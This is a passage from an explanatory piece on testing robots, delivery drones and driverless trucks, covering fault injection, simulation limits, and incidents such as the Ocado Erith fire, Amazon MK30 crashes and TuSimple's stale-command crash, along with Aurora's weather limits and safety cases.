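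Cao tested it with a simple form of fault injection, which means deliberately disrupting parts of a system during a test. For each task, a simulated robot had a 2% chance of standing still for two minutes, as if a person had blocked its way. If 50 robots each have one task, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them stops. Robots also sometimes started five seconds late, and the system sometimes lost their status updates.

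The table shows the average time a whole group of robots took to finish. The middle column shows results for an existing method that reverses the order whenever this looks helpful locally.

| Robots in group | Fixed order | Existing switching method | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 s | 238 s | 212 s |
| 20 | 396 s | 387 s | 297 s |
| 30 | 519 s | 502 s | 428 s |
| 40 | 621 s | 581 s | 534 s |
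| 50 | 793 s | 756 s | 648 s |

SCALE was 11–25% faster than the fixed order, while the existing method saved at most 6.5%, so how the software chooses the new order matters a lot. But reordering doesn't help when a robot breaks down partway through a crossing.

Cao also simulated 300 robots for three days with the same disturbances. SCALE mostly completed between 40 and 55 tasks a minute. One of the two existing industrial methods stayed around 30–35 but needed several interventions to resolve conflicts. The other briefly reached about 35. Its throughput began to collapse after 30 hours, too late for a one-day simulation to show, and it had almost stopped by hour 42 because it could not clear the accumulated deadlocks.

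### Tests with physical robots

Tao and colleagues compared ordinary PIBT with their own version, which accounts for turns. They first ran both in SMART on ten problems in a factory layout, with 10 or 20 robots. In every case, their version produced longer plans but the robots finished sooner, by an average of 23.3% with 10 robots and 20.2% with 20.

The planned lengths are not directly comparable, because the new version counts each turn as a step and ordinary PIBT does not. The new version also stops robots from repeatedly pushing each other off course, so accounting for turns may explain only part of the time saved.

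Both planners were then tested on three small wheeled robots, on a six-by-six grid with obstacles. With ordinary PIBT, two robots blocked each other after about five seconds and never moved again, while the third reached its goal after 41 seconds. With the new version, the third robot took 32 seconds and the other two reached their goals after about 36.

This was a single task, so it shows that the new planner can work on real machines but not how often it does better. Tao and colleagues explain that one robot kept requesting the cell occupied by the other, which had no room to move away. A simulation might have revealed that problem too.

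SCALE has had a much larger physical test, a three-day deployment in a working warehouse where 100 robots completed about 30,000 tasks. The software planned new movements every ten seconds, and path planning took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds of that. Cao reports that the robots ran without collisions or deadlocks. He did not run a rival system in the same warehouse, so the deployment does not show whether SCALE's throughput advantage of about 30%, measured in the simulation with 300 robots, holds in a real warehouse.

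### Amazon's DeepFleet

A simulator can also learn from records of real operations, which include delays its designers may not have thought of. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes four neural networks, each trained on between about 700,000 and 5 million robot-hours of movement data from Amazon's warehouses. The networks use information such as the robots' recent positions, directions, goals and loads to predict what the robots will do next. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a longer forecast.

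The researchers tested 60-second forecasts on seven days of records from seven warehouse floors, which they had kept out of the training data.

| Model | Main information used | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | Connections between robots and places on the floor | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
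| Robot-floor | Each robot and the whole floor | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as an image | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

Position error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths after the researchers align them in time as closely as possible, so a robot that takes the predicted path a few seconds late adds little to it. Congestion error is the relative error in the predicted share of travel time that robots lose because others are in their way. If the real share is 20%, an error of 3.4% means a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%. The robot-centric model therefore predicted congestion on a whole floor much better than the position of a particular robot.

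The image-floor model did worst although it was the largest, with 900 million parameters compared with 97 million for the robot-centric model. Its forecasts showed robots jumping large distances from one second to the next. But the models had different amounts of training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their design.

These averages don't show how well the models predict the minutes after a breakdown. The records also come from fleets that Amazon's existing software controlled. As with DiDi's replayed ride requests, predictions may become less accurate if new software sends the robots along different routes.

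Amazon has also claimed that DeepFleet improves its robots' travel time. The accuracy results do not support that claim, because they measure how closely the forecasts match recorded movements, not whether robots arrive sooner when Amazon uses the forecasts. The paper presents congestion forecasting and adaptive routing as intended uses of the models. Amazon could measure any gain in travel time by alternating a warehouse between its old and new software, as DiDi and Lyft did with whole cities.

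### The fire at Ocado's Erith warehouse

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the British online supermarket Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots collect groceries on a large grid. It was the company's largest automated warehouse, according to Reuters. About 800 staff had to leave the building, CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* reports, and nobody reported an injury. The London Fire Brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters. It called the fire "very deep-seated" and had it under control by 2:17 the next morning, according to The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide*.

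The day after the fire broke out, Ocado said that a collision between three robots appeared to have caused it. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), dated 26 July, states without qualification that the collision caused the fire. A day later, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the fire brigade considered the cause unclear at that stage. Neither account explains why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. A mechanical fault, a lost message or a software error could have caused the collision, but neither account gives evidence for choosing between them.

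The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, but the first orders prepared at the site afterwards did not go out until the following week. The site could handle up to 150,000 orders a week, or about 21,000 a day. Ocado fulfilled some orders from other warehouses and cancelled thousands. A simulator that only counts collisions would record one event involving three robots and omit the delayed and cancelled orders.

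Ocado had already lost a warehouse in Andover to fire in February 2019. Investigators traced the fire to an electrical fault in a battery charging unit, which set light to a plastic lid on a robot, according to Sharecast News' *Ocado says fire at distribution center puts 400 jobs at risk*. Ocado reviewed its fire safety that year and credits measures that followed with helping to contain the Erith fire. This is evidence of better fire protection, but not of better collision testing.

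Ocado Group describes no changes to its testing after the Erith fire. No cause has been published, so outsiders can't tell which tests would have helped. If a brake failed, for example, a test that deliberately disabled a robot's brakes might have revealed the problem, but more simulations of the path planner probably would not have.

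## Amazon's delivery drone: altitude errors, dust and an unexpected crane

A warehouse robot can usually stop safely when a part fails, but a drone that loses power falls. Amazon therefore deliberately disables parts of its delivery drone in flight to check that it can still land safely. Even so, a software fault caused two of the drones to fall out of the sky at a test range in December 2024. In commercial service, others have since hit a crane, an apartment building and two cables.

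### The MK30 and its tests

The current drone, the MK30, weighs about 83 pounds (38 kg) fully loaded and carries one package of up to five pounds. Six propellers lift it vertically, and it then flies on its wings at up to 73 mph. At the customer's address it descends to about 140 feet, drops straight down to about 12 feet and releases the package while hovering, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026). DroneXL's *Amazon Prime Air* (2026), a running record of sites and incidents, found no parachute in any filing or specification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the MK30 in October 2024, and Amazon began delivering with it in Arizona and Texas the next month.

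In an account of its test programme, Amazon divides hazards into three groups. Functional hazards are faults in the drone's hardware or software, human factors are operators' mistakes, and environmental hazards include wind, hail and toys in a customer's yard. Amazon's engineers adapted ARP4761, a standard for assessing aircraft safety. They also looked for single points of failure, such as one power source that supplied both a component and its backup. They created a test for each hazard and did simulated tests before the riskier ones in the air.

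Many of the flight tests use fault injection. In one, software stops a motor, its speed controller or a propeller, and the drone has to stay in the air, return and land on a reserved pad. In another, engineers disable the main flight computer to check that a backup takes control. They repeat both tests at different points of a trip, including just after launch and at delivery. In other tests, staff put a toy on the landing spot and pulled it away on a rope, and pilots flew an aeroplane and a helicopter at the drone to see whether it would avoid them.

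Fault injection is necessary because ordinary test flights reveal little about rare failures. Amazon reports that the MK30 made more than 6,300 development flights, totalling 1,070 hours. (Amazon later gave figures of 5,166 flights and 908 hours, without explaining the difference.) If a drone completes N flights without a crash, its crash rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Even 6,300 flights without a crash would therefore have shown only that the rate was below about one in 2,100. Amazon's drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day (Gil, 2026, *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation*), so a crash rate of one in 2,100 would mean almost three crashes daily.

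Amazon would need about 300,000 crash-free flights, all with the same hardware and software, to show that fewer than one flight in 100,000 crashes. Stopping a motor on purpose gives useful results in far fewer flights, but only about failures the engineers thought of.

### Two crashes in four minutes

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, gives the fullest account of two crashes at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. Amazon was testing a software update. Shortly before 10:00, a drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet.

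The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to the loss of power. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* repeats that finding. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, the wrong altitude came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and the flight software registered a landing and shut down the propellers. The update had also made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, according to the documents.

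Lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to reflect and return:

distance = speed of light × return time / 2

From 66 metres up, a pulse reflected by the ground returns after 0.44 millionths of a second, while one reflected by a raindrop one metre below the drone returns after about 0.007 millionths. If the software accepts the early reflection, it calculates an altitude of one metre. Raindrops usually reflect much less light than the ground, so ignoring weak reflections is one way to exclude them. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports that the update increased the sensors' sensitivity. That would fit this explanation, but the NTSB's statement of probable cause does not go into such detail.

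Amazon tested the MK30 for light rain during development. It says engineers submerged spinning motors and sprayed the drone with water from different angles and at different pressures. These tests can show that water doesn't stop the motors, but not how lidar software written later will handle raindrops. A software update can also make much of the flight record out of date, because earlier results may no longer hold for the functions it affects. Repeating the whole test programme after each update would take hundreds of hours, so engineers have to judge which functions an update could affect. For example, an update that alters the altitude reading can also affect whether the software switches off the motors.

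Amazon describes simulated tests as a step before flight, so the update had presumably passed some checks on the ground, but those checks may not have included false reflections.

### Conflicting accounts of the weather

Bloomberg reported that both drones were flying in light rain, but FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck lists visual meteorological conditions, which means a pilot could have flown by sight. Conditions in light rain often meet that standard, so the entry doesn't show whether it was raining.

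Both accounts could be accurate. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a later crash at Pendleton used weather recorded 20 minutes after the accident at an airport station one nautical mile away. If investigators used similar data for December, they could have missed a brief shower over the drones.

The timing of the crashes doesn't identify the cause either, because two failures four minutes apart could have come from a passing shower or from a fault that appeared whenever a drone began to land.

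What we can conclude about Amazon's testing from the crashes depends on the weather. If rain triggered the fault, dry test flights would have missed it because they didn't cover those conditions. If the day was dry, the new software got the altitude badly wrong in ordinary weather, a more basic error that earlier checks should have been more likely to catch. Either way, the immediate cause was a wrong altitude after a software update.

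### The removed contact switches

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had lidar and two squat switches, which are metal prongs that push in when the aircraft touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27 was designed to confirm a landing if two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon's engineers removed the switches from the MK30. Claims Journal reports that, according to three people familiar with the matter, a backup sensor of this kind might have prevented the crashes.

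This is plausible, because there was nothing at 217 feet to push in a prong. If both switches had been working, two of the three sensors would have indicated that the drone was still flying, and the motors would have kept running.

Amazon called the report misleading. A spokesperson said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 is safer than earlier models, and that regulators had validated its design. Switches can fail too. If mud or ice jammed both prongs in, their two false readings would override a correct lidar reading, and an MK27 could lose power in the air. Amazon may also have had less use for the switches once it stopped designing its drones to land in customers' yards.

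However, these arguments do not explain why the MK30 lost power. Amazon had said that no single point of failure could cause a loss of control, yet a wrong altitude reading was enough to switch off every motor. Amazon later said it used multiple sensor inputs to prevent one bad lidar reading from causing an accident. This suggests that the version tested in December had no effective cross-check before switching off the motors, although Amazon declined to describe how the system works.

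### When two-of-three voting fails

Suppose each of three sensors has a probability p of wrongly indicating a landing during a flight. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three are wrong is p³. A two-of-three vote gives the wrong answer in both cases:

chance of a wrong vote = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is one in 1,000, the vote is wrong on about one flight in 334,000, and a single sensor is wrong over 300 times as often.

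Now suppose that all three sensors are lidars of the same type. It rains on 1% of flights, and each lidar fails on 10% of those flights but never in dry weather. Each sensor still fails on one flight in 1,000 overall. But on a rainy flight p is 0.1, and the formula gives a 2.8% chance of a wrong vote. Across all flights, that is about one in 3,600. If a software fault always misleads all three lidars together, the vote gives no protection against it.

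| Arrangement, with each sensor wrong on 1 flight in 1,000 | Flights with a false landing signal | At 6,000 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 6 a day |
| Vote, sensors fail independently | 1 in 334,000 | 1 every 56 days |
| Vote, all three sensors unreliable in rain | 1 in 3,600 | 1.7 a day |
| Vote, one fault misleads all three | 1 in 1,000 | 6 a day |

The last row is a common-cause failure, where one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Rain has a similar effect in the row above, as storms did on the 20-leg delivery route. Engineers can reduce the risk by combining sensors that fail for different reasons, such as a laser and a mechanical switch. But the vote runs on software, so a faulty update to the voting code could defeat any combination of sensors.

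Backup computers have a similar weakness. Amazon's switchover test shows that a second flight computer can take control when the first one stops, but if both receive the same wrong altitude and apply the same rule, both will switch off the motors.

### Dust in Arizona

Amazon kept delivering to customers for a month after the crashes, then paused the service on 17 January 2025. It gave dust as the main reason and said, in a statement that Drone News Africa quotes, that the December crashes were "not the primary reason". Amazon had expected more dust around Phoenix than elsewhere and had designed the drone for it, but data from customer flights showed that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor. Amazon says this never caused a safety event in service but could have produced a wrong altitude reading in extremely rare cases.

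On 12 March the FAA approved Amazon's changes, including adjustments to altitude sensing, and commercial flights resumed in April. Dust and raindrops can both reflect a laser pulse, so the same changes may have addressed both problems. Amazon's statement does not rule out the crashes as a secondary reason for the pause.

Amazon had included dust in its tests but had apparently underestimated its effect on the sensor. The company found the problem by examining readings from normal flights, before it caused a crash. Counting crashes or failed deliveries would not have revealed it.

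### Crashes during tests

Amazon says it expects incidents in its tests and that they help it improve safety. The number of crashes at a test range is a poor measure of a drone's safety, since a company that runs harder tests tends to lose more drones. It matters more whether the engineers had staged the hazard that caused a crash.

FLYING Magazine reports that two drones collided at Pendleton in September 2024 during engine-out testing, in which a drone has to fly with a motor stopped. Another crash followed during a test on 21 February 2025, while customer flights were paused. According to the NTSB, staff had deliberately put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone over an MK30 as it hovered above the cart. The MK30 detected the second drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unintended takeoff, began to oscillate and crashed.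 The operator reported no mechanical fault, and the NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle.

Staff had combined two hazards that the MK30 was supposed to handle, and the drone hit one while avoiding the other. Testing each hazard separately might not have revealed this failure. The unplanned take-off may be more worrying, because a bystander could walk up to a drone that appears to have landed.

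In December, by contrast, the drones were making a practice delivery, with no staged emergency. The flights still served their purpose, because they revealed the fault at a closed range and nobody was hurt. But Amazon had flown the drones with an update whose fault could switch off every motor. If the fault did depend on rain, Amazon was also lucky that it rained, since the update might have reached customers after a run of dry days.

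### A crane on the route

The crashes in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025 had a different cause. Two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same construction crane within ten minutes, in calm weather with ten miles of visibility. The independent site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces the board's factual reports, which give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site 1.25 miles from Amazon's base |
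| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstructions |
| 7:30–8:00 | The crane goes up |
| 9:47 | The first drone departs |
| 9:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone departs |
| 9:58 | The second drone loses contact near the crane |
| About midday | Amazon's next scan is due |

The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the top of the boom was at about 197 feet. The operator estimated that the drones hit the crane at 150 to 165 feet. The first drone's last recorded altitude was about 200 feet, when it was 150 feet from the crane. The reports don't explain the difference between that altitude and the estimated impact height.

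Before each flight, Amazon's planning software uses a detailed model of the area to find a path around known obstacles, such as buildings and power lines. The morning scan may well have been accurate, because the crane was not yet up. An hour later, the same delivery needed a different route because of the crane, but the software's model did not include it. For the planner this was a concept shift, like the closed bridge in the earlier example.

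More frequent scans would reduce the risk but not remove it. With scans at 7:00 and midday, an obstacle that appears at a random time between them goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would reduce this to 30 minutes. If a drone passed every ten minutes, about three would still fly toward the obstacle before the next scan. The drone therefore also needs either live reports of new obstacles or sensors that can detect them in time.

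The MK30's cameras did not prevent the collisions. Amazon says the drone uses them to avoid other aircraft in flight, and obstacles such as trampolines and clotheslines while descending to a yard. In its account of the test programme, Amazon lists construction cranes among the equipment but does not explain their use. It does not state in either account that the drone could avoid a stationary crane boom at cruising speed. At 73 mph, an MK30 covers 107 feet a second, so the first drone was less than a second and a half from the crane at its last recorded position.

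Amazon had a better chance of preventing the second collision. The first drone stopped recording at 9:49:03, and according to NTSB Reports (2025), the second left more than seven minutes later, at 9:56:25. If Amazon had held all flights on that route after the first drone disappeared, the second would not have reached the crane. Amazon had less opportunity to do this in Pendleton. Test flights there averaged about ten minutes, so the second drone was probably already in the air when the first fell.

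The second drone descended from 200 to 60 feet in the last four seconds of its data, and its last recorded position was 160 feet beyond the crane. The descent may have been its fall after the impact, although FLYING Magazine notes that the order of events is unclear. The magazine quotes the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle pointed to "a systemic problem". The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause. DroneXL asked Amazon in September 2026 what it had changed after the crashes and received no answer.

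A simulator that uses the same map for the planner and the simulated city could never produce this accident, even if the map included cranes. To test for it, engineers would have to add a crane to the simulated city but not to the planner's map. They could then check whether the first drone detects the crane and, if it doesn't, whether the system stops the second drone from taking off.

### Cables, a wall and a garage

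On 18 November 2025, 13 days after Amazon began deliveries in Waco, Texas, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed out of a customer's yard. The strike damaged its propellers, but the drone made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the MK30 switches to vertical flight, scans the ground for a clear spot and lands there. Amazon practises this at the test range with simulated faults, obstructed landing zones and fog. The procedure seems to have worked in Waco, although the drone had failed to avoid the cable.

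On 4 February 2026, another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and fell to the pavement. Firefighters reported minimal damage and no fire, according to AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* (2026), and Amazon said it was investigating the cause. In September 2026, one drone in Baton Rouge and one in Waco made precautionary landings on grass. DroneXL found no reports of damage or injuries, and Amazon did not say what had triggered the landings. The safeguards may have worked as intended.

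The most recent crash was on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, Michigan. An MK30 had delivered shampoo to a back yard and was climbing away when it struck a fibre-optic cable, which knocked off a propeller, according to the customer. It landed on a neighbour's garage, tangled in power lines, but nobody was hurt. Gil bases the sequence partly on a preliminary FAA notice. *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident’s Garage* (Daleo, 2026) relies on local news reports and describes the cable as a power line. The FAA is investigating, and in late November the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate.

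In both Waco and Michigan, the drone came down into the yard without reported trouble, then hit a cable on the way up. Tests of the descent alone could therefore miss this hazard. Amazon's propeller tests may not represent it well either, because when software stops one propeller, the rest of the drone is intact and nothing is tangled around it. A cable can damage several parts at once, and at rooftop height the drone has little room to recover.

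Amazon describes such incidents as extremely rare. It doesn't state clearly which periods and types of flight its published totals cover, so DroneXL declines to calculate an incident rate from them. Even a very low rate would produce regular crashes at the present scale. If one flight in 100,000 crashed, Amazon would have a crash about every 17 days at 6,000 flights a day, or every two and a half days at the 40,000 daily flights that DroneXL counts in Amazon's FAA authorizations.

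## Driverless trucks and the limits placed on their weather

An operator can also keep its vehicles out of conditions it hasn't tested, but then they stay parked when those conditions occur. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that makes self-driving systems for heavy trucks, took this approach when it began hauling freight without human drivers between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. At first it allowed driverless trips only by day and in good weather. Over the next ten months it also allowed them at night and in dust storms, rain, fog and heavy wind.

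### How Aurora widened the limits

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the stated set of roads, weather, hours and speeds in which its operator approves it to run. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the launch, limits driverless trips to sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. It also rules out icy roads because Aurora had not designed the system to drive on them.

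| Date | What Aurora added |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dallas–Houston, by day |
| July 2025 | Night driving |
| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, with a response to dust storms |
| February 2026 | Rain, fog and heavy wind, and routes to Phoenix |

Aurora (2026) reports that each step came with a new software release. The company had planned to let its driverless trucks run in bad weather during 2025, but Trucking Dive (2025) reported in the autumn that the start of driving in rain and heavy wind had slipped by a couple of weeks, to January 2026. Aurora kept the old limits in the meantime.

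In a dust storm, Aurora's trucks slow down and, if necessary, pull over or leave the highway, so Aurora validated a safe response to dust rather than normal driving in it. Aurora says its trucks can now make driverless trips in rain and fog, but its announcement gives no rainfall rate or visibility at which they have to stop. Without those thresholds, outsiders can't check the rain and fog limits against a weather station, as they could with the original wind limits.

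Weather limits are also harder to enforce than limits on roads. Aurora's software can exclude unapproved roads when it plans a route, but the weather can change after the truck leaves. The route from Fort Worth to El Paso is about 600 miles, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*, so it takes more than nine hours at 65 mph. If a storm arrives earlier than forecast, the truck has to detect it and find somewhere to stop. A truck parked on the shoulder in heavy rain is a hazard too, so a weather limit reduces the risk from untested conditions but doesn't remove it.

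### What the limits cost and protected

Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that bad weather "constrained" the company's driverless trucks in Texas about 40% of the time during 2025. Aurora does not define "constrained", so the figure could include short delays as well as cancelled trips.

A long route meets more bad weather than any one place on it, which may explain why the Texas figure is as high as 40%. Suppose a route has five sections, each with a 10% chance of weather outside the limits. If the sections were independent, at least one would be affected on 1 − 0.9^5 = 41% of trips. Neighbouring sections often share their weather, which lowers the figure, but a cautious dispatcher will raise it by cancelling some trips that would have stayed within the limits.

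The restriction cost Aurora little money in 2025. Its revenue that year was $3 million, including loads hauled with a human operator on board. Even if weather had removed 40% of possible loads, revenue without the restriction would have been only about $5 million, and Aurora's operations used $581 million in cash. But the cost grows with the fleet. Aurora expects to finish 2026 with more than 200 driverless trucks earning about $80 million a year, and losing 40% of that would cost $32 million. Trucks and terminals also cost about the same whether or not the trucks are moving, so a fleet that runs for only 60% of its available hours has fixed costs per mile two-thirds higher than one that runs for all of them.

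Aurora also reports that all its driverless loads arrived on time. Both figures can be true if Aurora scheduled loads around bad weather or gave them to trucks with human operators on those days.

The benefit is harder to measure because it consists of crashes that didn't happen. As an invented example, suppose a truck has a serious failure on one trip in 100,000 in validated conditions and one in 1,000 in bad weather, and that 40% of trips meet bad weather. If the company ran every trip, it would have a serious failure about once in 2,500 trips, compared with once in 100,000 if it ran only in validated conditions. The company can avoid the added risk of bad weather without knowing how large it is. Waymo has used the same approach with its robotaxis during floods.

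### Why rain is a hard condition to simulate

Aurora's trucks combine cameras, radar and lidar. Aurora says that rain and fog impair cameras and lidar more than radar, and that its long-range lidar can detect objects more than 450 metres away. A truck travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres a second, covers 450 metres in about 15 seconds.

Rain can reduce this distance while increasing the distance the truck needs to stop:

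stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the truck reacts in half a second and slows by 5 metres per second every second on a dry road, but only by 3 on a wet one. From 65 mph, it stops in 99 metres on the dry road and 155 metres on the wet one. If spray hides a stalled car until it is 120 metres away, the truck can stop in time on the dry road, but on the wet road it could do so only from about 57 mph or less.

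A simulator has to model both effects. If its developers add raindrops to the camera images but leave the tyres with dry-road grip, the simulated truck will stop from 65 mph in 99 metres and pass the test. An engineer might find the images convincing and have no reason to suspect the result. Measurements from a wet test track would expose the error, because the real truck would need one and a half times that distance to stop.

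### How tests become a safety case

Aurora pledged in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) not to launch its trucking product until it had completed a safety case for driverless operation. A safety case starts with a general claim, such as "the trucks are acceptably safe to operate on public roads." Engineers divide this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. For example, a claim about rain might depend on claims that the truck detects heavy rain, chooses a suitable speed and pulls over when its sensors no longer work well enough.

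Aurora groups its safety claims under five principles. Its trucks should drive proficiently, fail safely, improve continuously and withstand threats such as cyberattacks, and the company itself should be trustworthy. Aurora keeps separate safety cases for different uses. When a human operator supervises the truck, the case relies partly on the operator's training and ability to take control, which can't support the case for a truck with no operator.

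Aurora also sorts situations by whether its engineers know about them and whether the truck handles them safely. Ice is a known danger, so Aurora doesn't send trucks out on icy roads. The hardest situations are dangers nobody has thought of. Aurora gives the example of a developer who never considered that a truck might carry wind turbine blades, so the software fails to track the load properly. Aurora says its own system has encountered this load and can handle it. An operator can't set a limit for a danger it hasn't thought of, so Aurora looks for such dangers through analysis, simulation, track tests and road driving.

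The different tests supply different kinds of evidence:

- Perception tests mostly use recordings from the road. If a truck meets debris, specialists label the object in the recording, and engineers check whether each new version of the software detects it.
- Other tests compare the software's plan with what an expert human driver did in the same place, such as when the driver began a right turn.
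- Synthetic tests generate many versions of a situation, including crashes that Aurora's trucks have never met. Aurora takes these from a US government list of crash types.
- Track tests cover situations that would be too rare or dangerous on a road. Aurora had never seen a person lying in a traffic lane on a public road, so it staged this on a track to collect sensor data.
- On supervised trips, operators flag unusual events. Engineers recreate these in simulation and vary them.

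This arrangement lets one real event improve many simulated tests. It also requires supervised trucks to drive in the rain before the simulator can include much realistic rain, which is a good reason to keep operators on board in new conditions.

Aurora says it ran more than four million tests before approving the February 2026 release. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how much the tests differed. Running 1,000 variations of each of 4,000 situations would give the same total as running four million distinct situations, but would cover far fewer conditions.

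Aurora also simulated fatal crashes that involved heavy trucks with human drivers on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora concluded that it would have prevented all 29. This is encouraging, but with only 29 crashes, the system could still fail to prevent as many as 10% of such crashes, even if the simulations were perfect and the crashes were a random sample. The crashes also came from human mistakes, so replaying them can show that the software avoids those mistakes but can't reveal crashes that only software would cause.

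### When a sensor, tyre or brake fails

Aurora defines a fault as anything that impairs its system or the truck, and gives a blocked camera, a blown tyre and an anomaly in the code as examples. The truck doesn't have to finish its trip after a fault, but it has to be able to stop or pull over safely. Aurora's *Capability spotlight* describes the usual sequence:

1. The system detects the fault and chooses a response, usually to pull onto the shoulder.
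2. It contacts a remote specialist and sends a description of the fault, the truck's condition and live sensor data.
3. The truck turns on its hazard lights, pulls over and stops.
4. The specialist confirms that the truck has stopped safely, and the truck stays still during the remote recovery process.

The truck can often clean a dirty sensor itself. Nozzles blast the lens with air and washer fluid, which takes a fraction of a second. If the view is still poor, the truck slows down or pulls over.

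A blown tyre can pull the truck sideways before a remote specialist has seen the alert, so the onboard software has to keep control. Aurora is arranging for ordinary breakdown services to change the tyre afterwards, according to Lockridge (2026) in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*.

A brake fault is even harder to handle, because the truck needs its brakes to carry out the planned response. It therefore needs backup equipment that can slow it down when the main brakes fail. Aurora relies on redundant systems to keep its trucks operating until they reach a safe place to stop.

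Developers test these responses with fault injection. Aurora first tested its fault system extensively in simulation. Before the driverless launch, its engineers also introduced artificial faults while the truck was on public roads, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. The system interpreted the faults as sensor damage, and the truck turned on its hazard lights, slowed and pulled over.

In a 2022 test by Kodiak, a rival developer, someone cut a cable to the self-driving system and the truck pulled over, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Parcel and Postal Technology International reports that Kodiak's system checks more than 1,000 processes and components ten times a second, including engine oil and tyre pressure. At 65 mph, the truck travels less than ten feet between checks.

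Cutting a cable tests more of the system than sending a false fault message, because the truck itself has to notice the lost signal. But a cut cable is an unusually clear fault. A loose connector that works on smooth roads, or a sensor that reports a believable but wrong distance, can be much harder to detect. Amazon's drones, for example, shut down in the air because of a wrong altitude reading.

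Weather and faults can also occur together. Muddy spray from a passing truck could cover several cameras and lidars at once. A test that disables one sensor on a dry day would miss this kind of common-cause failure. The truck would then have to find the shoulder of a wet road with its sensors obscured, beside drivers who also can't see well.

### TuSimple's outdated command

No weather limit could have prevented the kind of failure seen in an April 2022 crash. A truck operated by TuSimple, then one of the leading US developers, suddenly veered left on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona, and hit a concrete barrier. There were people on board, but nobody was hurt.

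The Wall Street Journal reported on the crash that August, citing an internal TuSimple report. According to the internal report, a person in the cab had not properly rebooted the self-driving system before engaging it, and the truck followed a left-turn command from two and a half minutes earlier. At 65 mph, a truck covers 2.7 miles in that time, so the command did not apply to the road ahead.

TuSimple attributed the crash to human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University disputed this in the Journal's report, arguing that the system should not have let anyone engage it in that state and that a truck should ignore commands even a few hundredths of a second old. Federal regulators opened an investigation.

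The researchers' argument is more convincing. People will sometimes restart a system in the wrong order, and designers should expect that. A simple safeguard would be to timestamp each command and have the steering reject expired ones. Occasionally rejecting a good command by mistake would be harmless if a fresh one followed almost immediately.

Ordinary simulation could easily miss this fault because a simulated trip usually begins with freshly started software and no leftover commands. Sanghi describes a similar integration failure in vehicles recovering from a fault. To find such problems, engineers would have to interrupt the system partway through a manoeuvre, restart its parts in different orders and then engage it again. They could do this on a closed track, or in simulation if they ran the truck's real computers and software.

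### What "90% complete" can mean

Kodiak also uses a safety case and reports what percentage of it is complete. In September 2026, Lockridge's magazine published the company's claim that its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the safety observer taking control. Kodiak plans to remove the observer by the end of the year.

A percentage like this measures progress through a list of work, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of safety. Suppose a safety case has 200 claims and the company has enough evidence for 180, so it is 90% complete. The missing 20 could concern paperwork or include braking on wet roads. If the truck can drive safely only when every claim is true, a 90% complete case doesn't yet justify driverless operation.

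The percentage can also fall when the company learns more. If engineers discover a new danger and add 20 claims about it, the case drops from 90% to 82% complete (180 out of 220), although the truck is no worse. A company that never looked for new dangers would have a steadier percentage. Software changes can also lower it by reopening claims that already had evidence. Torc, another truck developer, recommends producing the evidence automatically during normal development, which would make these claims quicker to recheck.

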